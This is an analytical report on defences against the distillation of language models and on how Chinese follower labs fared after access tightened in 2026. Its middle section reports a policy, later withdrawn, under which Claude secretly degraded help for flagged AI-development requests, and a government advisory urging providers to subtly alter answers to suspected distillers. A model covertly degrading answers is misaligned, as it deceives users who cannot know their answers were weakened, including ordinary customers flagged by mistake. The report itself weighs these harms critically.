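| Next token | Harm, $\Delta$ | Unaltered probability | With $\lambda$ = 1 | With $\lambda$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| "therefore" | 1 | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| a meaningless fragment | 3 | 1% | 11% | 54% |

A moderate setting mostly swaps one good word for another, while a high one fills the text with nonsense.

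Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The stand-in and the student were 3-billion-parameter models from different families. The teacher could still answer 70% of the problems correctly while writing traces that left the student worse than before distillation. When the researchers made the traces equally harmful by raising the temperature alone, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

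Accuracy alone doesn't measure how much these defenses harm users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases where antidistillation sampling left the final answer correct but filled the reasoning with meaningless tokens or a mixture of languages. This would hurt anyone who relied on the reasoning to check the answer.

Later methods try to avoid this damage. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites each trace after the teacher has finished it. On MMLU-Pro, students trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10%, close to guessing, while the teacher's measured accuracy went up. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) focuses on making alterations hard to notice, since a competitor that spots altered traces can discard them. It also describes LADS, which links the random choices in answers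 to similar prompts from different accounts. Each customer sees a normal answer, but a competitor that pools answers from many accounts probably gets less variety.

### Whether the harm lasts

Earlier tests of these defences measured the student immediately after distillation, but a real follower would normally continue with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added that step in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, then trained a half-billion-parameter student on each set of traces.

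All three sets made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the students taught with the two milder settings performed almost as well as one taught on unaltered traces. They also did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the altered text still helped them. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, mainly because it had made the teacher so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss of performance would probably be too much for a commercial service.

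Reasoning summaries also lost much of their value as a defence. Using open models, so that the full reasoning was available for comparison, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter student on approximate reasoning based only on summaries and final answers. After reinforcement learning, it had improved about as much as a student trained on the full reasoning. They also tested the summaries customers receive from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and disclosed their results to the three providers before publication.

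These students were tiny compared with a follower's flagship model, and they were trained on mathematics, where reinforcement learning can correct mistakes because programs can check the answers. Students may not recover in the same way on skills that are harder to check. The results still fit Lambert's view that a teacher's text mainly gives a student a starting point. If rough examples are enough for that, making them somewhat worse won't delay a follower for long.

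### Worse answers without telling the customer

In June 2026, Anthropic stated in the documentation for its new Claude Fable 5 model that it would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make Claude's help less effective without telling the user. The policy covered AI development more broadly, not just distillation. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) links to Wired's report on the protest that followed and includes Anthropic's reply.

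Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It had chosen hidden safeguards because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses, so visible ones take longer to make robust. A hidden safeguard could also be narrower and catch fewer honest requests. Under the new policy, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and users can see when this happens. Developers who use the API also get a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction altogether.

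Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended similar secrecy. They advised providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the outputs less useful to them. SecureWorld lists the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, different but correct routes to an answer, and variations in style. The agencies advised providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes but not suspected distillers, who could switch to another account or provider if they knew.

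The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers with no way to know. A blocked customer can at least complain or go elsewhere. SecureWorld adds that publishing the advice gives all heavy users reason to wonder whether their answers have been altered. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the agencies' allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development.

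The changes might not stay secret for long either, because the agencies themselves say that Chinese companies test output quality to detect countermeasures. Changes subtle enough to pass those tests may also be mild enough for reinforcement learning to undo, as it did in Javaheri and colleagues' experiment. Different but correct reasoning could even be useful training data. The case for hidden alteration is therefore weak unless the provider can identify harvesters with very few mistakes, in which case it could ban them instead.

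### Watermarks

A watermark may reveal that a student model was trained on a provider's answers, though it doesn't make those answers less useful for training. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step and makes tokens from one half slightly more likely, which readers don't notice. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up a weaker form of the same bias, and the provider can test for it in text the student generates.

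Suppose an unrelated model chooses from the favoured half 50% of the time and the student does so 52% of the time. If the choices are independent, the provider can compare the student's count over $n$ tokens with the normal random variation:

$$z = \frac{(0.52 - 0.50)\,n}{\sqrt{0.25\,n}} = 0.04\sqrt{n}$$

With 100 tokens, $z$ is 0.4, which could easily occur by chance. With 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 4, and a result that high would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000.

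Watermarking slightly restricts the model's choice of words, including for honest users. The larger problem is that finding the watermark in another model doesn't prove that its developer used the provider's service, because customers publish watermarked answers on the web and the developer could have trained on those. A provider could give suspected accounts their own watermark key, which would make a match much stronger evidence of harvesting. A developer might still remove the watermark by rewriting the text before training or by training the student model further. Even with proof, the provider would have to enforce a contract, possibly against a company in another country.

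### Useful answers are training examples

Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may need for her work and a competitor may want for training a model. If the provider leaves out steps, the proof becomes less useful to both. Defences work best where the two kinds of customer need different things. Most customers don't need the full reasoning trace or millions of answers spread over thousands of accounts, so providers can restrict those with fairly little harm to them. Javaheri and colleagues therefore suggest that defences applied to large batches of answers could work better than changes to individual ones.

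Providers can hide less of what coding agents do, because so much of the work happens on the customer's own machine. When Claude repairs a program, the provider can hide Claude's reasons for each step but can't withhold the repair from the customer who is paying for it.

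## What happened to follower labs after access tightened in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began acting more aggressively against labs that harvested their models' outputs. Within three months, people close to Chinese labs were telling reporters that losing access to these outputs had slowed the labs down. This is the closest thing so far to a test of how much followers depend on frontier models, but it was not controlled. Labs could still get some outputs, and the US government restricted their access to chips before the loss of outputs had much time to affect new models.

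### Two restrictions in three months

Many of the dates come from *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS of a November 25 report in The Information, a technology news site. The licensing deadline comes from VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | ByteDance's founder rules out distillation; Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |
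| September | Anthropic and OpenAI step up action against distillation |
| October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November 16 | The US Commerce Department announces a rule on overseas computing |
| November 19 | The rule takes effect |
| November 23 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.4, with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, still unfinished |
| February 17, 2027 | Deadline for some operators already serving Chinese labs to get a licence |

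The United States already barred sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese labs could rent the same chips in other countries. Under the new rule, a data centre outside the United States needs a licence to provide large amounts of that computing power to a company headquartered in China. Reuters described the rule on November 26. The machine-translated French version of its report on Boursorama, *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

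Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. New contracts don't automatically get that grace period, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026). Moonshot had agreed to pay $150 million for access to a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia, starting as early as 2027. It cancelled the deal after the announcement, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot had reportedly offered to pay about half up front, when 15% is typical, which suggests it wanted the chips badly.

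The restriction on outputs was less complete. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, and Anthropic claims a similarly large drop in harvesting. But in late October, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* described Chinese labs as a growing customer group for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful release. By early December many had turned to Google, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

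The autumn is therefore a weaker test than a complete loss of teacher outputs would be, because the outputs only became scarcer and worse. The overlap with the chip rule is a second problem. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes both distillation and smuggled chips. A single figure for the gap can't show which part has changed.

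### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reuters gave the fullest account of the delays, citing unnamed sources, and The Business Times carried it in English as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The sources blamed the chip curbs and the distillation crackdown for different problems.

| | Blamed on lost teacher outputs | Blamed on the chip rule |
|---|---|---|
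| Z.ai | Part of the delay to GLM-5.5, which the company had planned for November | A possible further delay, from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Slower development, by an unstated amount | Major releases at least 12 months apart instead of six, if the company loses all overseas computing |

Reuters' source, who blamed the defences for Z.ai's delay, said the company had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. The delay up to that point was only about a month, and the defences explain only part of it. The chip rule can hardly explain why the model missed November, because the rule was a week old when Reuters published. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the delay to chips alone and omits the defences, the only cause Reuters' source gave for the time already lost.

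GLM-5.5 is also very large, at roughly 3 trillion parameters. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime, is built on an existing model with 750 billion. A model four times the size would probably have taken longer to finish even with plenty of teacher outputs. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the lab made a large improvement without a new flagship, though it may have collected much of the training data before September.

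One of Reuters' two sources on Moonshot said the company rents the computing power it trains on, prefers foreign suppliers and couldn't replace the lost computing power in China. That source thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to about the middle of 2027. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule K4 would come out around January 2027.

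The other source said the defences had slowed Moonshot too, and that the company was trying harder to rent chips in Europe. Before the rule, Moonshot had discussed clusters of at least 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips there, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*, which relays a CNBC report. A cluster that size is far above the rule's threshold, so it would probably need a licence in Europe as well.

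Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot immediately responded to Reuters. Both have a reason to prefer an outside explanation for delays, since Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong and Moonshot is preparing to list. But blaming the loss of teacher outputs is awkward for Moonshot, which told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture and not from distillation. An insider's claim that the defences hurt is somewhat more believable because it contradicts the impression the company wants to give.

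Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation hurt sooner, because they affect the fine-tuning behind intermediate releases, while the loss of remote chips hurts the long pretraining runs behind flagships. The releases so far don't follow that pattern. Two intermediate models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4, came out after the crackdown began, and the model that the defences reportedly delayed was a flagship. Chan could still be right about how the damage occurs, because a flagship needs fine-tuning too. The intermediate models may also be weaker than they would have been with better teachers, which can't be judged from release dates.

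### DeepSeek's internal estimate

According to SBS, a source told The Information that DeepSeek had estimated internally that it would be nine months behind the best American models, up from three to six, if American companies blocked distillation completely. No complete block has happened, so the estimate isn't evidence of a delay at DeepSeek, though later articles have sometimes confused the forecast with an actual delay.

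The forecast is still useful because it comes from a lab that knows what its own models learned from and had no obvious reason to tell the public. It implies that distillation saves a lab three to six months. At the IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, that is equivalent to having 1.9 to 3.6 times as much computing power. This range fits Anson Ho's estimate of a several-fold saving and is a little below the IFP's own figure. The agreement may mean little if DeepSeek's staff worked from the same public estimates. The account of their work also comes from one unnamed person and has passed through two news organisations.

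When DeepSeek released V4 in the spring, it said the model was about three to six months behind leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Asia Times reported. If its staff still estimated the same gap in November, they had not seen it widen much, though it could have changed by a month or two within that range.

The forecasts for Moonshot and DeepSeek measure different things, but they can be compared. Suppose a lab's new flagship is $L$ months behind the frontier on the day it comes out, and the lab releases one every $T$ months. The model gets older while customers wait for the next one, so the average lag is

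$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

If $L$ is seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, the average lag is 10 months with releases every six months and 13 months with releases every 12. Moonshot's longer schedule would therefore add about three months to its lag on average, and six just before each new release. The increase would be smaller if Moonshot released intermediate models, and larger if the slower schedule came with weaker models. On the insiders' own figures, losing overseas chips does about as much damage as losing teacher models.

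### ByteDance's voluntary break

In July, before anyone had forced ByteDance to give up distillation, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use it to improve its models. The Economist's article in Hindustan Times relies on a paraphrase of his reasoning by LatePost, a Chinese technology blog. He said distillation might let ByteDance keep narrowing the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to truly overtake them. He also acknowledged that the decision was causing the company to fall behind.

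The ByteDance case avoids some of the problems with the others. ByteDance chose the date of its cut-off, months before the chip rule, and its other businesses can pay for computing power and experts. The investor Kevin Xu expects a cut-off to hurt independent labs most, so he would predict a mild effect at a company like this. ByteDance fell behind anyway, which suggests that money doesn't quickly make up for losing a teacher model.

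No public figure from Zhang shows how far it fell. The change may also have been smaller than it sounds. A 2025 study that looked for signs of distillation in models' answers found few in ByteDance's Doubao, long before Zhang's announcement. If that result is reliable, ByteDance had little to give up, and some of its lag must have another cause. Zhang was also explaining to his staff a decision that had set the company back, and he may have found it convenient to present the lag as a result of independence.

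The Economist reports that some Chinese researchers give another reason to stop distilling. They think labs may one day use AI models to build the next generation of models, and that this will take sophisticated infrastructure that a lab relying on distillation won't have built. ByteDance can afford to sell inferior models while it develops that infrastructure, but Z.ai and Moonshot are less able to do so.

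### What labs used instead

The quickest substitute was another closed model. As outputs from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, Moonshot began extracting data from Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions had become good enough to be worth learning from, according to a Reuters source cited in Boursorama. Because a lab needs only one frontier provider with weaker defences, the crackdown protected each provider less than it would have if all of them had acted together.

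Labs also changed how they use the outputs they can still get. Chinese employees told The Information that it was becoming almost impossible to obtain the full reasoning of the best American models. Some labs now ask an American model and their own model the same question, then have the American model point out errors in the other's answer and suggest corrections. They repeat this process. It takes more requests per example than copying answers, but the feedback addresses the student model's own mistakes, somewhat like on-policy distillation without the teacher's probabilities.

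Conversation logs are harder for providers to cut off. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says foreign developers buy logs from third parties with legitimate accounts, so banning accounts that harvest model outputs doesn't stop the supply. The logs contain real customers' tasks, but buyers can't choose the topics.

Open-weight models are the safest replacement. The clearest example comes from an American company, Thinking Machines Lab, which pretrained its model Inkling independently and then used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start supervised fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, wants American labs to sell training rights to other American companies, and this example supports its argument. The South China Morning Post has also reported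 that Inkling used Kimi's data.

Inkling fits Nathan Lambert's view that a teacher model mainly helps a new model get started. But it doesn't show that frontier labs were unnecessary. If Anthropic's allegations against Moonshot are right, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly.

This route also helps American followers more than Chinese ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on a widely used index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, so Moonshot would gain little from a weaker open-weight teacher, except in fields where that teacher is better. Z.ai could learn from Kimi, but that would leave it following Moonshot. American developers could lose access too, because Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to China's advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by Sequoia Capital.

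Xu expected paid experts to become a more common substitute for teacher outputs. Neither Reuters' sources nor the people in SBS's account mention a lab that hired experts to replace those outputs. This is only slight evidence against his prediction, because a few months is a short time to build such an industry. It does suggest that when a lab loses access to one teacher model, it first looks for another.

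### The gap before and after

Published comparisons can't yet show whether the crackdown widened the gap, because they use different tests and some cover models that labs trained mostly before September.

| When | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| August | Artificial Analysis on Kimi K3 | Comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
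| September | Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models | 3 to 6 months |
| Autumn | Epoch AI on GLM-5.3 and closed models, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Late November | Artificial Analysis on Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

The August reading, from The Business Times' *Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, suggests near parity with two American models. Those models weren't the frontier, because Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5 by then.

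The apparent sharp fall in the November scores can't be attributed to the crackdown just by comparing the 18-point gap with older ones. Tom's Hardware, which reports the scores, warns that Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks. The new version adds tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Fable 5.2 was also new, and a comparison made just after an American release will nearly always show a wide gap.

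Tom's Hardware presents Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months as a gap in general intelligence, although the comparison covered only cybersecurity, where Chinese models are often weak. It suggests that the gap has probably grown since Fable 5.2 came out. That may well be true, but faster American progress would widen the gap even if Chinese labs had kept access to all the models they learn from.

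A better measure would be how fast the Chinese models improve, regardless of the American ones. Someone could run K2.5, K3, K3.1 Pro and K4 on one fixed set of tests and see whether the gain per month fell after September. But K3.1 Pro came out only about a month into the crackdown, so any effect would show up more clearly in 2027 releases.

### What 2027 could settle

Events in the autumn gave some support to all three views. Followers slowed down and urgently looked for new teachers, as expected under the dependence view. But labs would also look for new teachers if distillation merely saved them money, so the search shows that outputs are valuable but not that they are essential.

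If teacher models only provide a start, tighter access should have caused a modest setback. That fits the short delay at Z.ai and the two intermediate models that came out anyway. Xu's forecast that independent labs would suffer most fits the complaints from Z.ai and Moonshot, though ByteDance's admission is an exception. On the computing-power view, losing access to model outputs sets a lab back once, by a few months, while a chip shortage sets it back further the longer it lasts. DeepSeek's estimate is about the size this view predicts for the loss of outputs, but the growing setback from losing chips is still a forecast.

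The views differ more about what should happen next.

| Lag behind the frontier | Dependence view | Teachers only give a start | Computing power decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that loses teachers but keeps its chips | Grows as the frontier finds new skills | Grows, then shrinks as the lab builds its own data | Grows by a few months, then levels off |
| Lab that keeps a good teacher but loses chips | Grows less than in the first case | Grows, because it can do less reinforcement learning | Grows and stays larger |
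| ByteDance, without teachers by choice | Keeps growing | Shrinks after a few releases | Depends on how fast its computing power grows |

Chinese labs differ in the chips they use, so comparing them could show whether they fell behind because of chips or because they lost access to teacher models. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia's chips with domestic ones, Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. If all four labs lose access to the best teacher models but Moonshot and Alibaba fall much further behind, chips would explain most of the difference. If all four fall behind by similar amounts, the loss of teacher models would be the more likely cause.

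Chinese chips may be too weak or too scarce for this to be a clean comparison. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do at most 2 quadrillion operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion, or 25 times as many. Output is also limited because SMIC, which makes most of China's advanced chips, can't buy the best manufacturing equipment. Alibaba and MiniMax have said they will move more of their work to Chinese chips, which will make the labs more alike during 2027.

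GLM-5.5 should provide the first useful evidence. A release in the first quarter that came within Z.ai's usual distance of the frontier would suggest the lab had found adequate substitutes. A weak GLM-5.5 would be harder to interpret, because its source blamed both restrictions. DeepSeek's next flagship would be a better test of the effect of losing teacher models if it were trained on Huawei's chips, and ByteDance's next models would show whether the lag that Zhang accepted was temporary. Kimi K4 will be the most informative about chips, provided that Moonshot can still learn from Gemini when it trains the model.

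## What would happen to followers if frontier training stalled

If frontier training stalled, followers could still learn from the best existing model, but no better one would appear. They would have as much time as they needed to catch up with that model, but only followers that can improve on their own would surpass it. Followers can also lose the benefit of frontier models through a cut, in which better models keep appearing but followers can't use their outputs, which makes it harder to keep up. This partly happened in late 2026.

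### A simple model of the gap

The following model is an illustration with round numbers, not a published forecast. It measures ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model. A follower makes some progress by itself, and it learns from the leader faster when there is more to learn:

$$\text{follower's growth} = s + kG$$

Here $G$ is the gap in points, $s$ is the follower's own growth in points per year, and $k$ is how strongly the gap pulls it forward. If the frontier rises by $f$ points a year, the gap changes at the rate

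$$\frac{dG}{dt} = f - s - kG$$

and settles at $(f-s)/k$.

Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year and followers stay 5 points behind, or four months at that rate. Both numbers are realistic. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro the next April, about 13 points a year. SCSP's scores for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 are 5 points apart.

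Very different followers fit these numbers. A follower with $s$ = 10 and $k$ = 1 gains 10 + 1 × 5 = 15 points a year, mostly through its own work. One with $s$ = 0 and $k$ = 3 also gains 0 + 3 × 5 = 15 points a year, but entirely by learning from the leader. A steady gap therefore can't show how much a follower depends on the leader.

A stall sets $f$ to zero, and the gap after $t$ years is

$$G(t) = \left(5 + \frac{s}{k}\right)e^{-kt} - \frac{s}{k}$$

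The first follower's gap to the leader is $15e^{-t} - 10$, which reaches zero after $\ln 1.5$ = 0.41 years, or about five months. The follower then has nothing left to learn from the leader but keeps growing by 10 points a year. The second follower's gap is $5e^{-3t}$, which halves about every three months and never reaches zero.

In a cut, the frontier keeps rising by 15 points a year. If access falls by 90%, $k$ falls to a tenth of its old value and the gap follows

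$$G(t) = 50 - 45e^{-kt/10}$$

where $k$ is the old value. The table adds a third follower, halfway between the other two.

| | $s$ = 10, $k$ = 1 | $s$ = 5, $k$ = 2 | $s$ = 0, $k$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall: time until the follower draws level | 4.9 months | 6.6 months | Never |
| Stall: position after one year | 5.9 points ahead | 2.3 points ahead | 0.2 points behind |
| 90% cut: gap after one year | 9.3 points | 13.2 points | 16.7 points |
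| The same gap in months of frontier progress | 7.4 | 10.5 | 13.3 |

DeepSeek reportedly estimated internally that a complete block would leave it nine months behind instead of three to six, which gives a rough check. With $k$ = 0, the three gaps after a year would be 8, 12 and 16 months. Nine months is closest to the gap for the follower that grows mostly on its own, but the report didn't include how long DeepSeek expected its gap to take to grow that large.

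### What the model leaves out

A 90% fall in harvested text probably wouldn't reduce $k$ by 90%. Chinese labs would still benefit from American ones in other ways, which tilmanr and Schaeffer say include returning researchers and help from American models. If distillation makes up half of $k$, losing 90% of it would leave gaps of 6.7 and 8.3 points after a year for the first and last followers in the table, instead of 9.3 and 16.7. Models also tend to learn the most from the first few thousand examples, so the remaining tenth of the text could provide more than a tenth of the benefit.

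The follower's own growth also depends partly on the leader, because some of it comes from ideas that frontier labs publish or that their staff take elsewhere. Fewer new ideas of this kind would appear in a stall. If 4 of the first follower's 10 points came from such ideas and disappeared immediately, it would need seven months to catch up instead of five.

Growth also depends on chips. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from remote access to foreign data centres and another fifth from smuggled chips. Losing both would leave about 55% of that computing power, which would set Chinese labs back by almost three months at the institute's rate of 3.25 months per doubling. Their growth would also slow if they couldn't add chips as fast as before.

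Followers could carry on if frontier labs stopped because of regulation or a lack of money. But if the labs stopped because current methods no longer produced better models, a follower would probably reach the same limit soon after catching up, and $s$ would fall towards zero. The model also has only one score, so it can't represent a follower that leads in mathematics and trails in cybersecurity.

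Swings in SCSP's estimates of the American lead suggest that $s$ and $k$ also don't stay fixed for long. The model is useful for comparing a stall with a cut, but not for predicting a date.

### The lag of open-weight models

Most measurements of followers' lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 ECI points. For the first months of 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. If the gap were 8 points instead of 5, the first follower would take eight months to catch up in a stall instead of five, assuming it kept improving by 10 points a year.

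How far open models lag behind closed ones depends a lot on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks. For each one, it sets a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same ones in January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

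Open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The researchers suspect that developers of open models sometimes train on public test questions or tune their models to the tests, which would inflate their scores on public benchmarks. Some of the difference may have other causes. To keep their questions private, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can lower the scores. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could make closed models look further ahead than they are.

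All these figures give the age of the closed model that a follower has just matched, not how long the follower will take to match today's best. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that estimating that time requires a forecast, which depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI speeds up research. In the model above, all three followers are four months behind today, but one would catch a stalled leader in five months, another in seven, and the third never would. Elon Musk made such a forecast in June 2026, saying that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027. Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint.

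A single release can also change the gap noticeably. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, its ECI score of 151.6 was 6.1 points below that of OpenAI's best model. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the gap is uncertain by several points.

### The falling cost of matching an old model

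If frontier training stalled, the leader would not pull further ahead during the months a follower spends training a model. Matching the leader's performance would also become cheaper as methods improved.

Mertens and colleagues' finding that the compute needed for a fixed, low score fell 50-fold over about 29 months works out at a factor of five per year. Suppose the leader used $R$ times as much training compute as the follower has, methods become $a$ times as efficient each year, and the follower multiplies its compute by $c$ each year. The time it needs to match the leader's last model is

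$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (a \times c)}$$

With $R$ = 10, $a$ = 5 and no new chips, the follower catches up in 1.4 years. If it also triples its compute each year, it takes about ten months. If efficiency only triples each year and the follower gets no new chips, it takes just over two years. This calculation doesn't use ECI gaps, and all three catch-up times are longer than the first follower's five months.

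Some real cases were faster. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142.0 in February 2025, took $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 three months later with an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and about six months later Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with less than a tenth of the compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Distillation may explain part of these savings, since American agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly learned from. A follower would keep any advantage from distillation if frontier training stalled, but would lose it if its access to frontier models were cut off.

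Once models reach a level of ability, the cost of using it also falls quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. This finding covers only the cost of running a model, and the developers of these small models often had larger ones to distill from.

The fivefold rate may be too high for matching a flagship, because it comes from a score well below the frontier. Frontier labs also discover many efficiency improvements, so methods might improve more slowly if these labs stopped doing research as well as training.

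The pauses of 2026 were far too short to test what a stall would do to followers. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. Other work continued at both companies. In the model, a follower would have gained only about 0.6 ECI points even during a complete two-week stop, much less than the uncertainty in a single score.

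### Who pays for the next flagship

Followers could themselves cause a stall. If a cheap model matches each flagship soon after its release, the flagship's developer has less time to earn back what it spent. Let a flagship cost $K$ to develop and stay on sale for $T$ months. It earns a profit of $p_1$ a month until a cheap rival matches it after $L$ months, and $p_2$ a month from then on. The developer recovers its money if

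$$p_1 L + p_2 (T - L) \ge K$$

Suppose the flagship costs $2 billion, stays on sale for 12 months, and earns $400 million a month until a rival arrives and $100 million a month afterward. If the rival arrives after six months, the flagship earns $3 billion. If it arrives after two months, the flagship earns $1.8 billion, which is less than it cost. The developer breaks even if the rival arrives after about 2.7 months. Lenders who expected a rival sooner would have good reason not to fund the next flagship.

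*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes investors' fear that AI models could become interchangeable goods with thin profits if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price. The paper says GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

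So far, however, the leaders' revenue has grown very fast. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that followers haven't yet taken enough business to stop anyone funding flagships. These figures don't measure how much business followers have taken, because customers can run a Chinese model on Fireworks without paying its developer, and a cheap rival can force a leader to lower its prices even if few customers switch. The leaders' revenue might have grown even faster without such competition.

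A follower that took too much of the leader's profit would lose its source of better teacher models. But no single follower has much reason to hold back, because its competitors would take any customers it gave up. This free-rider problem gives frontier labs a commercial reason to restrict their outputs, even if distillation never lets anyone overtake them.

Mint reports that the independent labs DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't profitable and need to keep releasing new models to raise money. Ivan Su of Morningstar calls stalling "an existential risk" for them. If the frontier stalled for a long time, an independent lab might be able to match the leader but struggle to persuade investors to fund further progress.

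### When AI models do more of the research

Frontier progress could also accelerate instead of stalling. Frontier labs have the best models and the most chips to run them on, so they can use AI to speed up their research more than followers can. In April 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho described this speedup as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The speedup could then widen the gap between frontier labs and followers, even if every follower kept its access to teacher models and the ratio of computing power stayed the same.

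If the frontier rose by 30 points a year instead of 15, the gap for the follower with $s$ = 10 would settle at 20 points, or eight months at the new pace. For the follower with $s$ = 0, it would settle at 10 points, which is still four months. The more independent follower would lag further because the progress it makes on its own doesn't automatically speed up with the frontier.

This probably makes dependence look too attractive. Collecting a teacher's outputs and training a student on them takes time, however fast the teacher improves. A leader whose models do valuable research may also keep them for itself.

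Followers could also use AI to speed up their research. ChinaTalk notes that AI research is mostly software work, and that Chinese labs seem to have gained most from American models in agentic coding, where the gap between their models is also smallest. The skill that matters most for automating research may therefore be one of the easiest to copy. A follower would still have fewer chips to run its AI researchers and test their ideas.

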